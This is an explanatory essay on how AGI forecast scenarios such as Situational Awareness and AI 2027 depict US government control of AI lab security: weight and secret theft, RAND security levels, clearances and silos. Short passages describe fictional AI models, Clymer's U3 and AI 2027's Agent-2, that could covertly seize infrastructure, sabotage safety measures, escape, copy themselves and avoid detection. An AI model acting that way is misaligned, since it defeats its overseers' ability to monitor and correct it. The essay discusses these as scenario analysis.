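# How short-timeline AGI scenarios depict government control of AI lab security

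## The scenarios and the security terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasts of its arrival range from a year or two to many decades. In 2024 and 2025 a few writers, some of them former employees of the leading AI companies, described in detail how AGI might arrive by about 2027. Much of what they wrote concerns theft. If a handful of American companies hold something that valuable, foreign intelligence services will try to steal it, and a private company probably cannot hold off a determined state alone. So in these scenarios the US government steps in to vet the staff, guard the buildings and disconnect the computers from the internet.

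### Three texts and their status

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He treats AGI within three or four years as a real possibility, argues that American labs are leaking what China needs to catch up, and calls for a crash security effort with government help. Most of the security measures in the essays are his recommendations, but he also predicts that if nobody acts early, the US government will eventually demand a crackdown anyway.

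*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 onwards, and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows. Their group, the AI Futures Project, published it on 3 April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is another former OpenAI researcher, and the team credits the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting its material in an engaging style. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario a forecast, "not a recommendation or exhortation". They hope its events do not happen, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AI-risk podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, knowing that each added detail makes the whole less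 likely. The overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when the writing began. Each dated event is therefore a best guess about one path, and the scenario could be broadly right even if many of those events are wrong.

Joshua Clymer, a technical safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025) as fiction and does not offer it as a prediction. In it, a model called U3 covertly gains control of its creators' infrastructure and sabotages the safety measures around it. *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, billed the story as fictional yet plausible. The story is an awkward case for lab security because the threat comes from a model already inside the lab.

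### What a thief would want

Training an AI model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it and has enough suitable chips can run the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, is the standard account of weight theft and draws on interviews with some thirty experts. It shows why the file is worth stealing. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a stolen model costs perhaps half a cent for every 750 words.

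Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods for training better models: a way of cleaning data, say, or a change of design that cuts the cost of training. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code. Others fit into a few sentences. Romeo Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, the supplement to the scenario that deals with security, estimates that a thief must move about 2 terabytes to steal a leading model's weights, but only about 1 kilobyte, roughly a long paragraph, to carry off a valuable share of a month's secrets. (Dean puts the ratio at around a million. His own two figures differ by a factor of two billion.)

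Model weights are easier to protect because the file is so large. A company can keep it on a few guarded servers, let researchers use the model through software that never hands the file over, and cap the rate at which data leaves the building. These measures don't stop an engineer from leaking a training method from memory. Algorithmic secrets are in people's heads, in chat messages and on whiteboards, so protecting them means controlling who knows what, where they work and whom they talk to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's companion report on secrets, draws on consultations with twenty specialists, who were most worried about human intelligence, such as bribes, planted job candidates or an employee talking too freely at a conference. Some thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of today's language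 models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says he thinks such secrets can be kept. He estimates that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of a given breakthrough, and says that quantitative trading firms guard methods an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, call complete isolation of these insights extremely difficult, perhaps infeasible.

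Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen method applies to every model the thief trains afterwards, but it is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out.

### Air gaps, SCIFs, clearances and silos

An air gap physically separates a computer network from all outside networks, so an attacker has to get a person or a device inside. States have done this, and Aschenbrenner's list of known espionage feats includes the infiltration of an air-gapped atomic weapons programme. An air gap also makes it hard for a company to sell access to its model over the internet. RAND's strictest level of protection keeps the weights on a completely isolated network "except for production use", and RAND noted that serving customers at that level would take further research.

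A SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, pronounced "skiff") is a guarded and shielded US workspace for highly classified material. The shielding helps block faint signals from computers that a well-equipped eavesdropper could otherwise read from outside the room.

A security clearance is the government's permission to handle classified information, given after a background investigation. A company can run its own checks on applicants but cannot grant a clearance or threaten leakers with prison on its own authority. Clearances have weak points too, and *Situational Awareness* lists the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government.

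A silo is a small group of named people who alone may know about a model or method, so that even cleared people don't see everything. RAND calls this a compartment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how silos become stricter as the threat grows. At first a team keeps its work to itself. The next steps add codewords and written lists of authorised people, then encryption that keeps one silo's data from another. At the strictest level, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive silos. These limits make researchers' daily work harder, because AI research often advances by combining ideas from different areas.

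### RAND's five security levels

Most of the texts describe how good a lab's security is in terms taken from RAND's 2024 report. RAND defined five classes of attacker by the resources they can spend on a single operation, then worked out with its experts which measures would stop each class. These measures define five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Team | Time | Budget for the operation |
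|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking and intelligence services | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million |
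| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets exclude the tools and access a state service has built up over decades, as well as its legal cover, so the gap between SL3 and SL4 is larger than the tenfold difference in money suggests. SL4 describes routine operations, and the top states can run more than 100 of that size a year. Only a handful get the level of effort SL5 describes.

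Each level has a benchmark listing measures that a system at that level would probably need. At SL2, the weights sit only on servers, never on laptops. SL3, the first level designed to withstand a dishonest employee, requires tight limits on who can access the weights and how. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 adds the isolated network and protection equivalent to that required for Top Secret compartmented material. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

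RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for, or most of their operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. The experts agreed on the lower levels but disagreed on the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet attainable and expected that reaching it would take help from the national security community. A first set of requirements, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, followed in 2026.

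No inspector certifies these levels, so any claim that a lab is "at SL2" is someone's judgement. The 2024 scale covers only weights, so Dean splits it into one version for weights (WSL) and one for secrets (SSL).

### Four degrees of state involvement

A security level describes how strong the protection is, not who provides it. A company could build an air gap without government help, and a government could run a poorly secured site. State involvement therefore needs a separate measure, with four degrees based on who writes the rules and who has the final say in a disagreement.

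- The company's own measures: the company decides what to guard and how, pays for it, and can relax any rule it has made.
- Voluntary cooperation: government agencies share warnings, test the company's defences or help to vet its staff, and either side can walk away.
- Rules imposed by contract: the government writes security conditions into an agreement that the company cannot ignore without legal consequences, though its own managers still run the work. An Other Transaction Authority agreement (OTA), a flexible form of US government contract, can serve this purpose. A legal order, for instance under the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the President direct private industry for national defence, binds a company in much the same way without its signature.
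- Direct state management: officials decide who enters, who works on what and what leaves the site. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, is the model most people have in mind.

Security becomes government-directed when the government imposes binding rules. The degree of government control depends on what officials have the power to do, not on whether they are present at the lab. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, that probes a lab's network at the lab's invitation is an example of cooperation, but the same team would be an example of management if it had the power to shut the lab down. In practice, cooperation and binding rules can be hard to tell apart, because a company may "volunteer" for what it expects the government to demand.

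### Lab security in 2024 and early 2025

The authors were describing the labs of their day, and their descriptions are now history.

*Situational Awareness* gives the harshest account of lab security. Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or silos, and that a spy could learn a good deal by going to San Francisco parties or looking through office windows. Much of this is anecdote, and he was arguing a case, but two of his examples rest on documents. Google DeepMind had published a framework with security levels from 0 to 4 and, by his reading, placed itself at 0. US prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI code by pasting it into a notes application on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF and uploading the files.

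Dean judged lab security in December 2024 slightly less harshly. He put companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 for weights because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at such a company could interact with the weights in their daily research, which left it vulnerable to a dishonest insider. He thought Google might be at level 3. These ratings are hard to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's zero, and neither man had inspected the systems he was rating.

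RAND did not grade any company, but it noted that one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked permanently, citing cases involving Meta and the French company Mistral. In *Security*, a talk for the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept model weights on their own laptops. Any lab where that was true fell short of SL2.

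VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* appeared in 2023, when RAND published an interim version of its work. In it, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, said that guarding the weights took up most of his time. Kokotajlo and colleagues depict a lab that remains vulnerable despite such efforts. Their fictional OpenBrain has a highly capable security team, about 5 per cent of its staff, but is still only at SL2 in early 2026, partly because management mostly blocks policies that would slow research.

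## Why security leads to a government project in Situational Awareness (June 2024)

Aschenbrenner (2024) makes his case for state protection in two chapters of *Situational Awareness*. In "Lock Down the Labs", which is mostly advice, he explains what American labs should guard, against whom, and why they won't manage it alone. He then forecasts in "The Project" that some kind of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028, stressing that he is describing what will happen, whether or not anyone likes it. He connects the chapters by arguing that a company can't hold off a state that has made theft its first priority, so the US government will have to step in once AGI matters that much to China. He considers this the single most likely course of the decade, but expects to have got important parts of it wrong.

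### Secrets first, weights later

Situational Awareness argues that stealing GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have helped a rival fairly little without the methods used to train it. Weights become worth an all-out effort to steal once a model can do an AI researcher's job, which Aschenbrenner considers strikingly plausible by 2027.

*Situational Awareness* argued that secrets need AGI-grade protection years before model weights do, because the labs were already inventing the methods for AGI. It expected them to run into a "data wall", a shortage of fresh training text, after which extra chips alone would not produce a better model. Getting past it would take a new method, perhaps reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or synthetic data that models write themselves. A spy who learned that method in 2025 could still use it in 2027. In June 2024, it predicted that the labs would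 leak the key breakthroughs for good within 12 to 24 months.

He also estimates that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result roughly threefold a year, so a few years of well-kept secrets could equal a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By his estimate, American export controls on chips raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, an effect that a single year of leaked methods would cancel out. His yearly rate closely matches a finding by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, which is also nearly threefold a year.

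Aschenbrenner thinks Chinese labs could use a stolen recipe because they train large models of their own, and so already have the hands-on skill of running huge training jobs. Some people doubt that a recipe is worth much without that skill. The recipe itself, such as the model's design and the rules for how big to make it, could be explained in a one-hour call. Each improvement is usually a discrete change, so it should fit into the thief's existing methods. RAND's specialists point out that secrecy protects such an improvement only until another lab finds it, which may take weeks or years.

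Securing secrets before weights, as he proposes, is harder than it sounds. In RAND's scheme, each level of protection for secrets includes the measures for weights at that level and adds more, because the weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. A lab that wanted state-proof secrets would therefore have to build most of the state-proof protection for weights at the same time. RAND's example of a lab with uneven protection has weights at level 4 and secrets only at level 2, because the lab thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights.

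Aschenbrenner wants work on securing model weights to start immediately. He expects it to take many years because it needs new hardware, a different cluster design and several rounds of trial and error. If the US reaches AGI before finishing this work, he thinks it will have to either press ahead and in effect hand the result to China, or wait for the security programme to finish and risk losing its lead.

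### The theft he fears most

For Aschenbrenner, an intelligence explosion begins when AI systems can do the whole job of an AI researcher. A lab could then run about a hundred million of them, and he thinks they could make ten years of progress in methods in one year. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress would increase efficiency by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He compares that to the step from GPT-2, which could barely string sentences together, to GPT-4.

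The theft that worries Aschenbrenner most would happen just before an intelligence explosion. China would copy the weights of the automated researcher and use them to start its own intelligence explosion, even if its labs had been far behind. The American lead would disappear. He thinks China might then skip safety precautions to go faster, and the US would feel it had to do the same.

Aschenbrenner disagrees with people who say that American labs could leak and still stay ahead by moving faster, because he thinks the size of the lead matters too. A lead of one or two years would let the US pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave no time to pause. He also doubts that the US would move faster, since he expects China to be better at building power stations and data centres. He adds that leaked weights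 might also reach Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* describes a milder version that doesn't require anything as sudden as an intelligence explosion. Chinese developers could use stolen internal models that automate research to build their next generation of models and reach long-term parity.

The harm from a theft would depend a good deal on chips, because automated researchers need them both to run and to test ideas. Aschenbrenner calls this need for chips the most important bottleneck on an intelligence explosion. He reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury that tens of thousands of academic researchers add little to progress at the frontier, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that automated researchers would make fewer mistakes and choose better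 experiments, and so get at least ten times more out of the same chips. Even if he is right, the bottleneck would slow a thief more than the victim if the thief has fewer or worse chips.

He thinks China can close that gap. By his estimate, its home-made chips are only two to three times worse for the money than Nvidia's, and in the past decade China has built roughly as much new electricity capacity as the US has in total. He admits it is a critical open question how many such chips China can make. If it can't make many, a stolen automated researcher would still help China, but less than it helped the lab that lost it.

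Aschenbrenner also considers a slower start, in which AI engineers speed up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27, near-complete researchers triple its pace in 2027/28, and the tenfold acceleration comes in 2028/29. Weights from the middle stage would already be well worth stealing, so labs would need to protect them a year or two before the tenfold acceleration.

### Why a lab will not pay for enough security

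Aschenbrenner calls lab security a tragedy of the commons. If strict measures slow research by 10 per cent, a lab that adopts them falls about five weeks behind a rival that doesn't over the course of a year. The benefit, keeping American methods out of China, goes to the whole country, including the rival, so each lab holds back from adopting them. If every lab accepted the same 10 per cent slowdown, none would lose ground to the others, and the country would keep a lead that grew at 90 per cent of full speed. He compares that with keeping no lead because China steals everything at once.

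Whether security measures that slow American labs are worthwhile depends on how much is leaking. Suppose the labs make one unit of progress a year and a share L of it leaks to China, so their lead grows by 1 − L. With perfect security and a 10 per cent slowdown, the lead grows by 0.9, so the measures are worthwhile if L is above 10 per cent. If they stop only half the leaks, the lead grows by 0.9 × (1 − L/2), and L has to be above about 18 per cent. Aschenbrenner thought nearly everything was leaking, in which case almost any security is worth the slowdown.

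The 10 per cent, however, is only an illustration, and the severest measures he lists would probably slow research by far more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give no percentages, but they expect minimal burden at the two lowest levels of protection for secrets, noticeable constraints at the third, and a fundamental change in how a lab works at the top two. Even if the full programme stopped every leak, halving the speed of research would be justified only if more than half of each year's progress would otherwise leak.

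Aschenbrenner's own example of quantitative trading firms points to another weakness in the commons argument. Those firms guard their methods without being forced to, because a leak hurts the firm itself. An AI lab has a similar reason to hide its methods from other American labs. One would therefore expect labs to adopt enough security on their own to stop competitors and ordinary criminals, but not enough to stop a foreign intelligence service. The speaker in *Security* guessed, some time after Aschenbrenner wrote, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. No lab publishes its level, but that guess fits this expectation better than the idea that labs ignore security altogether.

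Companies do seem to lack the incentive to go beyond that point. According to *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment, and no company gains enough from it to pay for it. The essay recommends a partnership between government and industry, but warns that government involvement carries its own risks.

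A rule that bound every lab equally would also solve a commons problem while leaving the labs private. Aschenbrenner's argument for a government project therefore depends on his other claim, that companies couldn't build adequate protection even if all of them wanted to.

### What only a state can supply

The evidence for that claim is thin. Aschenbrenner notes that state hackers regularly break into Microsoft, despite its wealth and long experience with security. Russian hackers had recently stolen its executives' emails, along with government emails that Microsoft hosts. He also cites an unnamed "high-level security expert", who estimated that even after a complete private crash programme, China could probably still steal the AGI weights if it made them its top priority. The expert thought that reducing the risk to below 10 percent would take, more or less, a government project. This is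 one person's guess, and outsiders cannot check how the expert reached it.

Aschenbrenner thinks a government would secure an AI lab better than a company could. It can impose security clearances and criminal penalties, which no company can, and it can physically defend a data centre. The NSA and other agencies also have staff who know how state attackers work because they do similar work themselves. A company could buy some of this protection, but he thinks the expertise on state attacks exists almost entirely inside government.

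RAND's specialists lean the same way, but more cautiously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the top two security levels "might require" support from the national security community and that some measures might be out of reach without it. IFP, an American policy institute, later published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5, written by people who had worked on RAND's weights report. So there is fair support for the view that labs need the state's help to reach the highest security levels. That help can include clearances, intelligence briefings and NSA testing, none of which requires the government to run the lab. Security alone doesn't quite justify Aschenbrenner's step from "only possible with government help" in the first chapter to a government project in the second.

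Aschenbrenner concedes that governments don't have a perfect record of keeping secrets either, and his own list of espionage feats includes two against governments, which targeted the atomic weapons programme and clearance files.

The labs' starting point was also somewhat better than he suggests, because the zero he read in Google DeepMind's framework is on DeepMind's own scale. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, level 0, labeled "Status quo", covers industry-standard controls such as multi-factor authentication and tests in which a friendly team attacks the system. Level 1 corresponds to about SL3 on RAND's scale, and level 4 to about SL5. A lab at Google's level 0 could therefore be at SL2, which is where Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic. *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* calls the zero surprising, having assumed that Google was already at level 2 or 3.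 Even SL2 is far from enough security to stop a state.

### The list of measures

Aschenbrenner says that he can't give a proper account of what AGI security would take, since he has never worked on the classified side, and he recommends RAND's weights report as the best public source. His own list is meant as a taste:

- Data centres with no connection to outside networks, as well guarded as the most secure military bases. That means cleared staff, fortifications, a response team on site and tight control over who comes in.
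- The same protection for inference sites, where finished models run. He thinks people underrate this risk. Once models can do research, labs will want to run them on every chip they own, and he expects the inference fleets to be much larger than the training clusters. Each of those sites will hold the weights.
- New hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even while a chip is working on them, and extreme scrutiny of the whole supply chain for that hardware. He warns against relying on the encryption alone, because attackers regularly get round it by reading indirect signals from the chip.
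- SCIFs as the workplace for all research staff.
- Clearances, extreme vetting and regular integrity tests for those staff, together with constant monitoring, rigid silos and much less freedom to leave.
- Sign-off by several people before anyone runs any code. A single bad employee then can't act alone.
- Strict limits on outside software, and networks that meet the general rules for Top Secret compartmented information.
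- Constant, intense test attacks by the NSA or a similar body.

For employees, this would be closer to working at a weapons laboratory than at a software company. RAND's specialists describe similar conditions for their top security level, with all sensitive work done at approved sites, limits on researchers' travel, and perhaps living quarters on the premises.

An air gap raises the problem of how a lab could keep selling customers access to its models. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain this in the security chapter, but he gives a partial answer in the second chapter. He expects the first uses of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to be mainly military. Civilian products would follow once the dangerous period had passed, much as Boeing built bombers for the Air Force and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. The security measures he lists make more sense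 for a defence project than for a company that has to fund itself through subscriptions.

### From company best practice to a crackdown

Aschenbrenner doesn't ask for all of these security measures at once. He thinks the labs only have to stay ahead of China's actual effort, and in 2024 he believed that the Chinese leadership hadn't yet grasped what AGI would mean. So the first stage is ordinary good practice, at the standard of a secretive hedge fund or of Google's protection of customer data. Private companies could manage that on their own, and it would probably stop normal industrial espionage.

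In the second stage, over the next couple of years, foreign intelligence services commit more people and money, and the labs work with the government to quickly adopt much stricter security measures.

In the third stage, which he expects if the labs put off the first two, Washington eventually finds the situation unbearable, perhaps only on the brink of superintelligence, and demands a crackdown. Labs that had tightened security step by step would have learned to work under it, but labs starting from nothing would have to introduce cleared staff, SCIFs and isolated networks all at once, in the middle of an arms race, and would lose much more research time. He argues to executives who resist security because it slows them down that the slowdown is coming anyway, and that starting early makes it smaller.

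A lab that tries to stay just ahead of spies can't see how hard they are trying, so it might find out that China had moved to the second stage only after losing what it was guarding. RAND's reports suggest keeping a bigger margin. RAND wrote in 2024 that if AI advances quickly, adequate security needs investment "starting today", well beyond what labs were on course to spend. Its 2026 report on secrets advises any lab that may one day need the top levels to plan now for the slow items, such as special buildings, personnel vetting and supplier checks.

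A lab can also tighten security too early. If AGI takes twenty years, a lab that moves its staff into SCIFs in 2025 will have slowed its work for little benefit. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a retrospective on a personal blog, Aschenbrenner's proposal for government control depends on rapid gains in capability, decisive military stakes and AI that stays controllable. The argument for harsh security also depends mostly on the first two.

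### How the government project begins

Situational Awareness' *The Project* bases its forecast on the response to Covid. It describes how almost nobody in power took the epidemic seriously in late February 2020, yet within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars in spending. Aschenbrenner expects the same pattern with AI, with a long period in which officials seem to pay little attention, then an abrupt and clumsy reaction. His rough timeline, as of June 2024, is as follows.

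| Period | What he expects |
|---|---|
| 2025/26 | AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats PhDs at raw problem-solving |
| Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Labs leak the key breakthroughs for AGI unless security improves |
| 2026/27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre, and officials ask whether the country needs an AGI Manhattan Project |
| Late 2026 to 2028 | The project gets under way |
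| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way |
| 2030 | Superintelligence |

What changes the mood is partly the steady improvement of the models and partly fright. He expects a first terrifying demonstration, perhaps a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself. He also thinks it fairly likely that the trigger will be the discovery that Chinese spies are already inside the labs, at which point every member of Congress will have a strong opinion. (*Against Aschenbrenner*, as the July 2024 reply to him is called, accuses him of making this world likelier by describing it.)

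Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He doesn't expect soldiers to seize the labs or researchers to become government employees, though he doesn't rule it out. The big cloud companies, the AI labs and the government might set up a joint venture through defence contracts, and Congress would pay for chips and power. The labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they had "voluntarily" made commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would then move to a secure location. He notes that this would give companies an unusually large role in building a weapon of mass destruction, since they make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a complete one.

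The arrangement could start as rules imposed by contract and become direct state management without anyone announcing the change. If officials choose the site, vet the staff, control who leaves and merge competing companies, they are running the project, even if it is still nominally private.

Security is one of several reasons he gives for the project. He doesn't want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks commercial competition would push labs to race through the intelligence explosion, and that only a government could order a months-long pause or enforce a nonproliferation agreement on other countries. Still, he writes that the need for security would be enough by itself. He is much less sure that the project would be run well, and he calls its competence perhaps the most important open question.

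By its own dates, *Situational Awareness* largely forecasts the security failure that its advice is meant to prevent. If the key methods leak by mid-2026 and the project begins between late 2026 and 2028, the government will take over too late to keep them secret. The weights might still be safe, but Aschenbrenner says that protecting them takes many years, and his timeline allows only one or two between the start of the project and the intelligence explosion. He acknowledges at least part of this problem, writing that a government that steps in only at the very end will find the secrets and weights already stolen.

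### Fission secrecy and the Manhattan Project

The security chapter opens with an argument among physicists in 1939. Leo Szilard wanted to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals so that Germany couldn't use them, but Niels Bohr insisted that secrecy had no place in physics. Most of Szilard's colleagues rejected his proposal.

Aschenbrenner draws on a story about graphite from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. In autumn 1940, Enrico Fermi measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, and the result suggested that it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons down so that a chain reaction can continue. Leo Szilard begged him not to publish the result. Fermi lost his temper but reluctantly kept quiet. Early in 1941, in Heidelberg, Walther Bothe made the same kind of measurement, got it wrong, and concluded that graphite wouldn't work.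 The Germans had no American figure to compare it with, so they turned to heavy water, a decision that Aschenbrenner says ultimately doomed their bomb.

The parallel is good in some ways. The secret fit on a page, and the scientists who held it had always published everything. Nobody could have known in 1940 how much the result would matter.

But the danger then was publication, not spying, and Fermi protected his figure by not publishing it. By Aschenbrenner's own account, the leading labs had already stopped publishing their advances by 2024, so they were following Szilard's advice. The remaining danger was theft, and the Manhattan Project is a better precedent for that. State control made spying harder there, through guards, vetting and strict compartmentalization, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union.

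Fermi's silence about graphite helped only because Bothe, in Germany, measured it incorrectly. An AI lab with enough chips can run its own experiments, and China has capable labs. RAND's 2026 report cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with leading American ones on several tests after training on reportedly about a tenth of the computing power, partly because of better methods. The reported budget left out earlier research, and The Cipher Brief mentions claims that DeepSeek trained one model on ChatGPT's outputs. These caveats weaken the evidence, but the case still suggests that keeping some AI secrets will gain only months, not the years gained by keeping Fermi's.

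Fermi kept quiet because a colleague repeatedly asked him to, without any security clearances or guards. The episode therefore supports Aschenbrenner's first stage, in which scientists and companies choose to be careful early on, better than it supports his claim that only the state can keep the research secure.

Situational Awareness also uses the later history of the bomb to show how slow governments are to start. After Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to the President, an official committee on uranium achieved little. Fermi waited months for $6,000, about $135,000 in today's money. Szilard believed that official sluggishness delayed the project by at least a year. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

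That is at least two years from the first warning to a serious programme. If opinion in Washington shifted in 2026 or 2027 and officials then moved at the same pace, the AGI project would start in 2028 or 2029, when Aschenbrenner expects the intelligence explosion to be under way. His timeline requires the government to move at closer to the speed it showed in March 2020. Congress can approve money that quickly, but by his own account, protecting the weights from state actors takes much longer.

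## Control tightened step by step in AI 2027 (April 2025)

Aschenbrenner expects Washington to overlook AI for a long time and then react all at once. In *AI 2027*, published ten months after his essays, the US government gains control of OpenBrain in small steps over about a year. Officials take four of those steps by signing or amending a single defence contract.

Kokotajlo and colleagues trust their forecast more through the end of 2026, where they mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and they think events could then move up to five times faster or slower than described. The original contract is the only government action toward OpenBrain that falls before 2027, in the part they trust more. The scenario also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played wargames) and comments from more than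 100 people. In a note added to the website in November 2025, they explain that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

The story rates each model by how much it speeds up research on algorithms. A multiplier of 3 means that, with the AI's help, OpenBrain learns in one week what would otherwise take three. About half of AI progress comes from adding computing power, which the AIs don't speed up, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

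| Date | What the AI can do | What prompts the step | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1: multiplier of 1.5 | Executives' fear of Chinese theft | OpenBrain raises its own security from SL2 to SL3 |
| Late 2026 | Improved Agent-1: about 2 | Military demand for hacking, data analysis and research | A Department of Defense contract |
| January 2027 | Agent-2: 3, and perhaps able to survive outside the company | The danger of the new model | A silo of 200 staff and 50 officials |
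| February 2027 | Agent-2: almost as good as the best human hackers | OpenBrain's briefing | Extra security terms in the contract |
| Later in February 2027 | The same model | China's theft of Agent-2 | Military and intelligence personnel on the security team, most outside connections closed |
| May 2027 | Agent-3: better than the best human coders | A briefing on Agent-3, and worry about secrets that staff can pass on by word of mouth | Clearances within two months for everyone working on the models |
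| August 2027 | Agent-3: 25 | The speed of progress and fear of losing to China | Fewer internet connections, wiretaps on employees |
| October 2027 | Agent-4: 50, better than any human AI researcher | A leaked memo about Agent-4's behaviour | The Oversight Committee |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | Safer-1: 20 | A shrinking lead over China | A merger of rival labs' computing power under the DPA |

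### The company acts alone

By early 2026, OpenBrain is using Agent-1 to speed up its own research, which makes theft more damaging. A year earlier, the worst loss would have been some algorithmic secrets. Now China could make its research almost 50 per cent faster by stealing Agent-1's weights. OpenBrain's executives recognise the risk and, without any official asking them to, raise the company's security to SL3 by the middle of the year, though that still wouldn't stop a determined state.

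Dean explains why a company would wait until 2026 to tighten security. Through 2025, DeepSeek's freely downloadable models were close to the American frontier, so a lab had less to lose if its weights were stolen and more to gain from letting many employees work with them. Once a model speeds up research, a six-month lead can grow by itself, and a company will put up with some inconvenience to keep it.

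Agent-1's research ability also gives OpenBrain an excuse for secrecy. Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes to the story that safety researchers had long warned about labs using such models internally, because research might then move too fast for people to follow. OpenBrain instead cites the same danger as a reason to tell the public less. Outsiders fall further behind on what the newest models can do, which helps explain their anger in October 2027.

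Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence is planning to steal OpenBrain's model weights. Its officers think they can do it, but probably only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They decide to wait for a better model than Agent-1, even though OpenBrain may have made theft impossible by then.

### A contract for services, then a silo

In late 2026, the Department of Defense starts buying hacking, data analysis and research services from OpenBrain through an Other Transaction Authority agreement. The agreement has a DX rating, which marks the work as high priority, but military bureaucracy still slows the start. OpenBrain announces the deal quietly. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they are not at all confident that the government would choose this kind of contract, and that they picked one only to be concrete.

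AI 2027 mentions no security terms in the contract at this stage. The contract matters because it gives officials something to amend later. In the text that the AI Futures Project posted in April 2025, the department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain, while on the current website it "quietly but significantly begins scaling up" its contracting. In the newer version, the military is already a customer.

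In January 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human engineers at designing and running experiments. OpenBrain's safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to break into other servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The tests don't show whether it would try. OpenBrain cites the danger in deciding not to release the model, but it also wants to keep Agent-2 for its own research and is still improving it.

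Only a silo of about 250 people knows everything Agent-2 can do. Kokotajlo and Lifland break it down as follows.

| At OpenBrain | People | In government | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who make models more capable | 140 | White House | 15 |
| Security, monitoring and control | 25 | Department of Defense | 10 |
| Teams that test for dangerous abilities | 15 | Department of Energy | 10 |
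| Executives | 10 | CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | 10 |
| Alignment researchers, who try to give the models the intended goals | 10 | US AI Safety Institute (AISI) | 5 |
| **Total** | **200** | **Total** | **50** |

All fifty officials in the silo come from the executive branch, so Congress has no representative there. The intelligence agencies are not listed separately, although the NSA is part of the Department of Defense and may hold some of its ten places. The officials are there to be informed, and the story gives them no power over the company, so the silo is still a form of voluntary cooperation.

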